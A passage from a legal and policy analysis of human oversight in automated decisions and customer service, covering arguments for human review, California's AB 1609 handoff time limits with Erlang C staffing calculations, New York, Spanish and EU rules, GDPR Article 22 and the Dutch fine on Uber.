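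An obvious reply is that bad oversight should be improved. Sterz and colleagues call for overseers to have authority and information, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training them on cases where the system is wrong and making sure that their careers do not suffer if overrides slow the work down.

Green also opposes leaving algorithms unsupervised, but would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval. The agency should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or suits the decision badly, even with an overseer. This leaves a narrower version of the reliability argument, in which the law requires a human only where evidence shows that the human improves the results.

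### The operator who takes the blame

A person who cannot improve the results may still take the blame for them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who had limited control over an automated system but is held responsible when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

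One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps, which made things much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters, including the one that clogged and set off the accident. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to "human error".

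Elish sees the same pattern in the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while that software was driving. Even so, the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver had been watching television and was partly to blame, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge called impossible.

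Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the fault, and that investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. She examines how the public, mostly in the United States, assigns blame, and leaves legal liability aside.

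Supporters of a human requirement can answer that someone must be accountable and a machine cannot be. Elish agrees, but which human should be accountable is still an open question. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a "tracing" condition, which is met when the system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. At Ruth's bank, the manager who decides how suspicious the filter should be probably meets this condition better than an analyst with a few minutes for each file. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that a system can shape an operator's attention and confidence while the operator remains formally responsible for the decision. A law that holds only the analyst accountable would therefore misplace the blame.

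### Appointing someone to doubt the system

Both arguments so far treat distrust as a problem. The legal scholar Johann Laux treats it as a resource, drawing on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's work on democracy. Sztompka observed that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. They hold regular elections because rulers may turn out badly, and they let courts review what governments do. Citizens can then risk trusting the government because they do not have to rely on its good character. Applied to automated services, the argument is:

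1. People can reasonably trust a powerful institution that they cannot check if its own rules assume that it may fail and give somebody the job of finding out.
2. Automated services are powerful, and their customers cannot check them.
3. Human overseers can have the job of finding out when an automated service fails.
4. Therefore the law should require such overseers.

Laux extends the distrust to the overseers, who may lack skill or have the wrong incentives. He wants evidence that they are competent, limits on their powers, openness about how they work, and ways for the people affected to appeal. He also suggests that groups should make some decisions, as juries do, in case one member is corrupt. Outside auditors should serve for limited periods so that they do not grow too close to the companies that pay them. He acknowledges that these measures can conflict, since regular rotation gives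 auditors less time to become experts.

*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* reaches a similar conclusion from the user's side and treats some distrust as a crucial part of using AI in a way that respects people's autonomy. Appointing a person to doubt the system could weaken that distrust. If Ruth knows that the bank employs somebody to question its filter, she may stop questioning it herself, which is reasonable only if the employee really does question it. An outsider cannot tell whether an overseer who approves 2,000 freezes in a row has a very good filter or has stopped paying attention. Publishing evidence of overseers' performance, as Laux demands, would answer this objection in principle, but it would require testing overseers as well as appointing them.

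An overseer also needs to know what to look for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price complain that rules often require a human without saying what the human is for. An overseer told only to doubt the fraud filter might look for missed fraud, wrongful freezes or unfair treatment of some group of customers, and could do well at one while neglecting the others. Laux admits that fairness is harder to measure than safety. Courts face the same difficulty and still provide a useful check, partly because they give reasons that others can challenge.

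Even if this argument succeeds, it does not show that every decision needs a person. A regulator could do the doubting, or an auditor who examines a sample of freezes each month. The argument is a better reason to require a supervisor for the whole system than to require the analyst who reads Ruth's file.

### A right to a human answer

Some people would want a human answer even from a perfectly accurate service. On the philosophers' stricter definition of trust, they can trust a service only if somebody in it can owe them an answer. Their argument does not depend on how many errors the human catches:

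1. Anyone who makes a decision that seriously affects a person should hear that person's reasons and answer them.
2. Only another person can do this in the full sense.
3. Therefore people have a right to a human decision, whatever the machine's accuracy.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) is the most thorough critique of this right and deals with decisions by the state. Huq argues that every machine decision has some human element, because people design, train and adjust every algorithm. The right is therefore meaningful only if it requires a person's judgement after the machine has classified somebody.

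Huq takes seriously the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. Taylor's case seems to show why everyone should be able to reach such an official, but Huq gives several reasons for doubt:

- **Dignity:** an official who judges people hastily, or takes a dislike to them, may humiliate them more than an impersonal system would. Miss D's call with NatWest was an example of this risk.
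- **Explanation:** another piece of software may explain an algorithm's decision better than a human reviewer can.
- **Error:** people with weak cases will appeal too, and wealth and education may predict who appeals better than merit does. A benefit granted wrongly may also be one that a needier person goes without.
- **Repair:** correcting one case at a time can delay fixing the data or the algorithm for everyone.

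Huq supports the point about error with evidence from American criminal courts. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq regards as a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq concedes that a difference between two sentences does not by itself show that either is wrong, so this is weaker evidence than a count of errors would be.

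Huq concludes that people would do better with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that uses sound data and meets industry standards. Huq would still have humans make decisions that have a moral element or for which there is too little data. These exceptions are based on what machines could do in 2020, so they would narrow as machines improved.

Much of this does not answer someone who believes that Taylor was entitled to a hearing however accurate the decision was. That person can accept every figure about errors, because the disagreement is over whether a hearing has value apart from its result. Huq suspects that the wish for one may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", but admits to having no complete response to the view that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on their taking part. A bank does not claim a citizen's allegiance, so a defender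 who wanted to extend the right to Ruth would have to base it on the bank's power over her money.

Other scholars defend parts of the right. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the common assumption that machines will be an improvement because people decide badly. They argue that decisions about human beings raise special emotional and moral considerations. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right, modelled on due process, to challenge an AI's decision, in addition to rules for the system as a whole. Their proposal weakens Huq's point about repair, because an agency can both correct Taylor's record and fix the software.

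*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) is more pessimistic. It considers the purposes of the right in EU data protection law, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has "failed on all counts". It argues that the law should find other ways to protect people's agency, and that a human in the loop cannot do this alone. Part of the argument still holds, because if the aim is for people to be able to affect what happens to them, they need somebody, or something, that has to respond to them.

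### What each argument requires of the human

| Argument | What the human needs | When the human could go |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake | Presence that customers can see | When people use the service as readily without one |
| Reliability | Accuracy, so that corrections prevent more harm than they cause | When measured results are at least as good without one |
| Institutionalised distrust | Independence from those who build, run or profit from the system | When another independent check does the job as well |
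| Right to a human answer | Authority to listen, change the outcome and give reasons | When the person affected freely gives up the right, but not because the machine is accurate |

One person may meet some of these requirements and fail others. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to have AI draft unemployment benefit rulings from hearing transcripts and other documents. A human referee would review and sign each draft. The department hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

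The referee's signature would provide presence. Five minutes leaves little time to check a draft against a transcript, so accuracy would depend heavily on the AI. Independence also looks doubtful, because the department would investigate every disagreement with the AI, giving a busy referee a reason to agree. The referee would have authority to revise the ruling, but a claimant might fairly ask whether a referee who signed reasons drafted by a machine had really given them an answer.

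If a human is required so that people will use a service, a change in public attitudes could remove the reason for the requirement within a few years. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may eventually call for governments to use AI in place of human decision-makers. A requirement based on a moral right depends less on popularity, although Shany (2023) finds that advocates of new human rights have in practice relied on broad political support as well as on moral claims and an analysis of the problem.

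Under the reliability argument, an organisation needs evidence before it can withdraw the human operator. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, describe four stages in which AI first advises people, then shares decisions with them, then acts alone within limits under human review, and finally acts independently while people govern its policies. They insist that each reduction in human involvement should follow measured improvement. If the same evidence showed that the human was doing harm, the reliability argument would be a reason to remove the human even if customers objected.

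A service may also withdraw its staff from some customers and not others. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for elites' exemption from automated treatment, as when the well-off keep human lawyers or a select few get human review in content moderation. Suppose Ruth's bank kept analysts for its wealthiest customers and left everyone else, including Ruth, to the chatbot. Under the uptake argument, Ruth would have no complaint as long as people kept their accounts. Under the reliability argument, she would have none if the chatbot made no more mistakes than the analysts. But if the bank owes its customers a human answer, it owes one to Ruth as much as to its wealthiest customers.

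## Rules that let a customer reach a person

A bank required to let Ruth speak to a person could still leave her on hold until she has lost the flat. A law that gives customers a right to reach a person therefore has to specify which companies it covers, how a customer asks, how long the wait may last, who counts as a person, what excuses a failure and who can penalise it. Such a law covers contact with a person, while human review of decisions falls under separate rules.

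California's governor signed AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, California is the first state to set a time limit for the handoff from machine to person.

### The terms of AB 1609

The act, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces in full, covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue across the United States. A customer is anyone whose account address is in California, even if they are travelling when they call. The act exempts services that offer a free version with the option to pay for more. It applies whether or not the company uses AI, so a large retailer with only a phone line and a long queue must also comply.

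Customers have to ask for a person, and during business hours every customer service channel must give them a simple way to do so, such as a menu option or a common spoken command. A chatbot may still answer first, but the company may not present it as human and must say clearly that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

After the request, the company must make a good faith effort either to connect the customer to an agent within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment, within one business day, for an agent to contact them. Once an agent answers, the company must try to keep each hold to 15 minutes and the total to an hour. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

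Suppose Ruth's bank were in California and she asked for a person at ten on Friday morning. The bank could comply with the act by offering her a call at ten on Monday, long after her deadline, because the act has no faster route for urgent cases.

The "good faith effort" standard loosens the limits further. A company meets it by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. The National Law Review, a legal news site, points out that a company is not automatically liable each time it misses a limit. This protects a company that staffs its phones sensibly but has an unusually bad morning, though it also gives a poorly staffed company room to argue about what is commercially reasonable. Emergencies, outages and other unforeseen events beyond a company's reasonable control fully excuse a missed limit.

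The act exempts some services that people depend on heavily, though not banks. It does not apply to hospitals when they communicate about care, appointments, billing or insurance. It also exempts credit bureaus, which federal law already requires to investigate disputed entries, and telephone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's own rules. Yet Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote the bill, had named health care and utilities in a press release, *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act*, as services where failing to reach a person can have serious consequences.

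Only public prosecutors can enforce the act. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $10,000 is 0.002 per cent of revenue. The act does not specify whether each slow call is a separate violation. Customers cannot sue under it, but the National Law Review notes that they may be able to base a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law on a violation.

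### From five minutes to fifteen

The bill that Zbur introduced in January 2026 would have given customers a person within five minutes. Its main terms then changed as follows.

| Version | Time to reach a person | Time on hold | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes at a time, 10 in total | Meet the limit |
| April 2026 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes at a time, an hour in total | Make a good faith effort |
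| Final act | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | 15 minutes at a time, an hour in total | Make a good faith effort |

The Communications Workers of America, a union whose members include customer service staff, sponsored the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes the union's concerns about customers stuck in loops of scripted replies and workers whom AI might displace. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), a coalition of unions added that people lose hours of work over simple problems and that someone who cannot reach a pharmacist may come to harm. Protecting jobs and helping customers require different tests, because a company could employ more agents without solving more customers' problems.

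In the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), eleven business groups argued that the five-minute limit would make agents rush. Their best example is a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer and wants to transfer a pension. The agent has to confirm the death, the caller's identity and the legal documents, and hurrying makes fraud easier. New staff and callers who speak another language also need more time. The groups predicted "massive costs" but gave no figure.

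This argument is stronger against limits on hold time than against a limit on the first wait. An agent checking an executor's papers may need to keep the caller on hold for more than five minutes, which the March version would have penalised. A caller who has not yet reached anybody gains nothing from a longer wait. The legislature could have relaxed the hold limits and kept the five-minute limit on the first wait, but it relaxed both.

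The March version also seemed to require every covered online business to offer phone support, which the Chamber said would take hundreds or thousands of staff. The final act does not require a company without a phone line on 1 January 2027 to add one. In June the cut-off was 1 January 2026, according to the Senate committee's analysis. Under the later date, a company could close its phone line during 2026 and not have to reopen it, as long as customers could promptly reach an agent another way.

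Twenty-two industry groups still opposed the bill in June. One of them, InternetWorks, argued that offering a chatbot to even a few users could oblige a company to provide human support for everyone, so companies would switch to static help pages. But by then the bill applied to large companies whether or not they had a chatbot, so dropping it would not have exempted them.

Fifteen minutes is longer than most customers say they would wait. The Senate committee cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 per cent preferred waiting at least a minute for a person to using an AI assistant immediately. Of that group, 16 per cent, or about 13 per cent of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more. These are stated preferences and don't cover a case like a frozen house payment, but they suggest that many callers would give up before a company exceeded the limit.

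### What a time limit means in staff

The Erlang C formula gives the number of agents a company needs to answer calls within a time limit. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed it for telephone exchanges in 1917, and call centres still use it. Suppose a company receives 60 calls an hour, lasting 10 minutes on average. The workload is the number of calls an hour multiplied by their average length in hours, which is 60 × 1/6 = 10. Ten agents could keep up only by talking without a pause. Because calls arrive irregularly, their queue would keep growing, so the company needs more than ten.

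With n agents, the chance that a caller has to wait at all is:

C = X ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! + X), where X = (aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − a)

If s is the average length of a call, the share of callers who reach an agent within time t is:

share connected = 1 − C × e^(−(n − a) × t/s)

With 11 agents, C is 0.68. For a 15-minute limit, the exponential term is e^(−1.5), or 0.22, so the share connected within the limit is 1 − 0.68 × 0.22, or about 85 per cent.

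| Agents | Average wait | Connected within 3 minutes | Within 5 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.8 minutes | 49% | 59% | 85% |
| 12 | 2.2 minutes | 75% | 83% | 98% |
| 13 | 57 seconds | 88% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 14 | 26 seconds | 94.8% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 12 seconds | 98% | 99% | over 99.9% |

To connect 95 per cent of callers in time, the company needs 12 agents on duty for a 15-minute limit and 14 for a five-minute limit. It has to fill each of those places throughout its business hours, which are 50 or 56 hours a week under AB 1609, so it must employ more people than the table shows.

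The stricter limit requires a smaller percentage increase in staff at a large call centre, where busy and quiet moments even out. With 600 calls an hour instead of 60, meeting the same target takes 102 agents with a 15-minute limit and 105 with a five-minute limit, an increase of 3 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in the small centre. Since AB 1609 covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, many of them probably run large centres. A company that divides its agents by language or product loses some of this advantage, because each group then has its own queue.

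Sudden demand is a more serious problem. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objects that companies use chatbots largely to absorb surges in demand. The formula supports this concern. If calls rise by a tenth, to 66 an hour, 12 agents connect only about 85 per cent of callers within 15 minutes, down from 98. At 72 an hour, the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. An appointment system, which the final act allows, helps by moving some calls to a quieter hour.

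The formula also supports the Chamber's worry about rushed agents. If the company cuts the average call from ten minutes to nine, 11 agents can connect 98 per cent of callers within 15 minutes, which previously took 12. A manager can therefore meet the limit by taking a minute off every call instead of paying for another agent.

The Erlang C formula assumes that calls arrive at random at a steady average rate, that their lengths follow an exponential distribution and that nobody hangs up. In practice, some callers do hang up, which shortens the queue for everyone behind them, so a company can improve its average wait by losing its least patient customers.

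### New York City's proposed rule

New York City proposes to require evidence instead of setting a time limit. On 20 October 2026, its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published a draft rule against what it calls "doom loops", in which automated replies send a customer round in circles. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city and to any system in which technology does substantially all of the communication, including old-fashioned phone menus.

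New York's draft would require companies to disclose the automation at the start and offer a transfer in a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", with an estimated wait. Customers would not have to give a reason, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026). The draft doesn't guarantee an immediate conversation, because if no agent is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company could tell the customer how to get human help later, for example through a phone number, an email address or a message with a stated time for the reply. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, quotes a public comment from a pharmacy customer who would have been content with a voicemail inbox.

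A company that provided none of these routes would be legally presumed to have engaged in a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice, and it would have to produce the evidence to rebut that presumption. In California, by contrast, the prosecutor has to show that a company did not make a good faith effort.

The proposed records would make enforcement much easier. According to PYMNTS, companies would have to keep logs for three years showing whether each automated interaction offered a transfer, whether the customer used it and what happened next. AB 1609 does not require such logs. Reason Foundation criticised the March version for the same omission, pointing out that the state would have to prove repeated delays from customers' complaints alone.

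Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 for a third violation, and companies might also have to compensate customers. A separate city bill, the POWER Act, could let customers sue over violations and claim up to $2,500 for each, according to the National Law Review. The draft rule would also prevent companies from escaping liability by blaming their technology, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

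The rule might not help Air Canada's customers, however. Infobae reports that it would not apply to companies under federal jurisdiction, including airlines and national banks. The draft's definition of customer service includes fraud claims and disputes, but Wells Fargo and Bank of America, whose automated filters froze many accounts, are national banks, so their customers might not benefit either.

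The rule was still a proposal on 26 November, when WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) described it. Sundaram and Infobae put the public hearing on 19 November, but Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) puts it on 18 December. Infobae and Legal 500 both give 18 December as the deadline for comments. The city has set no date for the rule to take effect, and Sundaram reports that companies would have a transition period once it does.

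### Spain and the European Union

Spain's customer-service law, Law 10/2025, is much stricter about speed. It covers providers of basic services such as energy, water, transport and telecommunications, and large companies in other sectors. These companies may not rely on automated systems alone, and a customer who phones can ask for a person. Companies must answer 95 per cent of these requests in under three minutes on average. The law dates from December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt.

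The small call centre above would need 15 agents to answer 95 per cent of calls within Spain's three minutes, since 14 would narrowly miss the target. That is three more than it would need to answer the same share within California's 15 minutes. California accepts a late answer if the company made a reasonable effort. Spain instead allows a fixed share of late answers, which an inspector can check against call records without asking what the company intended.

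EU Directive 2023/2673 on distance financial services gives customers a right to human intervention but doesn't set a maximum wait in minutes. Its rules have applied since 19 June 2026 and cover contracts that consumers make without meeting the seller, such as a loan or an insurance policy bought online. If the seller uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, the consumer can ask for a person before signing and, "in justified cases", afterwards. The person must use the same language as the information about the contract.

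The right belongs to a set of rules on explaining financial products, so its main purpose is to help people understand what they are buying. Someone choosing a mortgage has a clear claim to it, but someone in Ruth's position already has a contract with the bank and would have to argue that a frozen house payment was a "justified case". That argument seems strong, but the directive does not define the phrase. Even if she won, she would be entitled to reach a person, but not necessarily one who could lift the freeze. Her own bank is British, so the directive does not bind it.

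### A person who cannot help

AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support as the company's employee, contractor or representative. The act does not require the agent to see the customer's file, understand the problem or have any power over the outcome. The agents who spoke to Miss R and Isabel would both meet this definition.

Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that human representatives will solve customers' problems under New York's proposal if they have to follow a script or lack authority, and he warns that the cost of compliance may raise prices, the National Law Review reports. Brinsa describes a company with such representatives as having "staffed the dead end". A script also removes much of the reason for preferring a person, since a representative who may only read out approved answers has no more discretion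 than a chatbot.

The FCC, the US communications regulator, has also asked for comments on letting callers transfer to a representative based in the United States. The transfer would not help a caller with a fraud problem if the new agent had no access to the fraud system.

A person's authority to act matters most when the dispute is about money. New York's department cites a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner, which Brinsa summarises. Customers who used a chatbot got returns and cancellations resolved 58 per cent of the time, but billing disputes only 17 per cent of the time. A person could probably resolve more billing disputes if they had the power to cancel a charge, but might not without it. The survey does not compare the two cases.

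Reason Foundation proposes replacing time limits with a standard based on whether customers get their problems resolved, by a person or a machine. This would reward a company for giving its agents authority, but somebody has to decide what counts as resolved. Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, also asked of the city's draft how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had solved a problem. Companies have an incentive to choose a generous definition. Many count a conversation as a success if it never reaches an employee, so a customer who gives up is counted the same as one who gets a refund.

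New York's draft would provide a partial check by requiring companies to count, at least once a year, the automated interactions resolved without a transfer and those in which the customer had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. Many repeat contacts would suggest that some problems counted as resolved were not. The repeat count would still miss people who gave up for good, and it could include customers who returned with a new question. A regulator could reduce both errors by phoning a random sample of customers a week later and asking whether the problem was solved.

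Giving agents more authority can also reduce the number of agents needed to meet a time limit. Suppose that ten of the 60 calls an hour come from people whose problem wasn't solved on an earlier call. If agents could solve those problems on the first call without making it longer, the company would receive 50 calls an hour. Ten agents would then connect 96 per cent of callers within 15 minutes, a target that previously required 12 agents.

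## Rules that require a person in the decision

An agent who answers the phone within 15 minutes satisfies California's customer service act even if that agent cannot unfreeze an account. Other laws govern the decision itself. Some, such as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restrict what software may decide alone, so an organisation must either involve a person or meet extra conditions. Others, such as Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act, require companies to build and run AI systems so that people can oversee them.

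### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging people's behaviour solely by automated processing.

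European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds an organisation even if nobody objects. Under its three exceptions, software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

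Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid it by employing somebody to click "approve". The authorities' 2017 guidelines therefore require human involvement to be meaningful. If a reviewer approves every score without considering it, Article 22 still applies.

Dividing a decision between two companies does not necessarily avoid Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a lender then refused the loan. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled (case C-634/21) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would escape Article 22, and the lender might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. The agency therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that an employee at the lender made the decision if that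 employee almost always follows the score.

The court did not set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. Its second ruling, C-203/22 in February 2025, made such reliance easier to investigate. Organisations must explain to the person the procedure and principles they actually applied. If they want to protect a trade secret, they must submit it to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer.

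### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber for breaking Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

The authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers and temporarily deactivated the accounts of those suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, says the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

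Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report based on the decision itself. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a compliance company's blog post, notes that the authority announced the fine without publishing the full decision, so outsiders could not check its evidence on the disputed point.

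Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, and there is no final judgment, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary posted on 8 October by the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities. The amount of the fine may well change. It equals about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The same article cites an analysis which found that close to 40 per cent of GDPR fines, by value, had been annulled or were under challenge.

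If the authority has its facts right, the case is legally simple, because nobody looked at the decisions before they took effect. An earlier Dutch case was harder. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a claim by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that it had a human in the loop, but the court found that the human reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, adds that the drivers had had no personal contact with Uber. Companies can learn more from that ruling than from the fine about how good a review must be.

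A newer claim tests how far Article 22 reaches. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* sets out a foundation's argument that Uber also breaks the prohibition when its software sets drivers' pay and decides who is offered each ride. If the foundation wins, Uber would have to qualify for one of the exceptions or change how it allocates work, because no company could have an employee consider every ride offer before it reaches a driver.

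The EU has adopted a stricter rule for account suspensions. According to Kaamel, Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A company cannot avoid this requirement through a contract or the worker's consent.

Article 22 may become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of conditions under which software may decide alone. At present, a company struggles to show that automation was "necessary" for its contract with a customer if it could easily have used a person. Under the proposal, the company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The change was still a proposal when the Dutch authority fined Uber.

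### Permission with safeguards in the UK

The UK has loosened its rule. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", and notes that the change does not apply to decisions made before that date.

An organisation in the UK may now let software alone make most significant decisions, with two restrictions. A decision based on sensitive data still requires explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. An organisation also cannot justify an automated decision by a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a set of pre-approved purposes for which it need not assess the effect on people. Preventing crime is one of these purposes, so Ruth's bank would need another legal basis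 for its fraud filter, such as ordinary legitimate interests, and would have to weigh the filter's effect on its customers.

Under the four safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the UK regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), distinguishes human intervention from human involvement. Involvement happens while the decision is being made and determines whether the safeguards apply, whereas intervention happens afterwards, when someone asks for it. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, describes the same two roles.

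If a bank has an analyst properly consider each freeze before it takes effect, the decision is no longer solely automated and the bank does not owe the customer the four safeguards. A bank that leaves the decision to software has to provide a reviewer only for customers who ask. Few are likely to ask, so automating the decision will usually be cheaper. Some customers will not know that they can ask. PPC Land cites research by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

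Ruth's case fits the UK rules closely. According to the ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a decision involves some evaluation of personal information, and her bank's filter compared her payment with the pattern of recent scams. The draft gives an automated freeze on a bank account as an example of a decision that can be significant. Nobody at the bank had looked at the payment. The bank was therefore allowed to freeze the account by software alone, but it had to tell Ruth which factors led to the freeze and how to challenge it, and the chatbot told her neither.

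Ruth can insist on a reviewer with authority to lift the freeze, which California's act would not give her, but the timetable is much worse. The bank must respond "without undue delay" and within a month, and it can take two more months if the request is complex. Ruth could argue that any delay past her one o'clock deadline is undue, and the draft tells organisations to consider how far people can reverse a decision's effects within a certain time. But it sets no shorter limit for urgent cases.

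The draft may also encourage cruder software. A system that only applies a rule a person set in advance does not make its own decision, and the ICO gives the example of a business that accepts only certain payment cards. A bank could argue that the same is true of a filter that stops every first payment above £25,000 to a new recipient. The filter would stop many house purchases, including Ruth's, yet her right to a human reviewer might then depend on whether the bank had used this simple rule or a more accurate model. A court might well reject the argument, because the effect on her would be the same in both cases.

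### When involvement is meaningful

Several legal texts now describe what a person must do for a decision to count as partly human. The UK's guidance on automated decisions is still a draft. The ICO's consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists it as forthcoming. By then the regulator had become the Information Commission. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the Commission must also write a statutory code that courts will have to take into account, but the code is not expected to take effect until 2027.

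California sets its test for human involvement in binding regulations, and businesses must comply with the duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

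The next table compares the two tests and applies them to the analyst at Ruth's bank.

| Element | UK draft | California | What Ruth's analyst needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision | A control that releases the £40,000 |
| Competence | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output | Knowledge of which genuine payments the filter tends to mistake for scams |
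| Information | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information | Ruth's account of the purchase and a way to confirm it |
| Time | No minimum | No minimum | Long enough to read the file and ring the solicitor |
| Influence before the decision takes effect | Review before the organisation applies the decision | No separate rule on timing | A chance to approve or reject the freeze before it starts |

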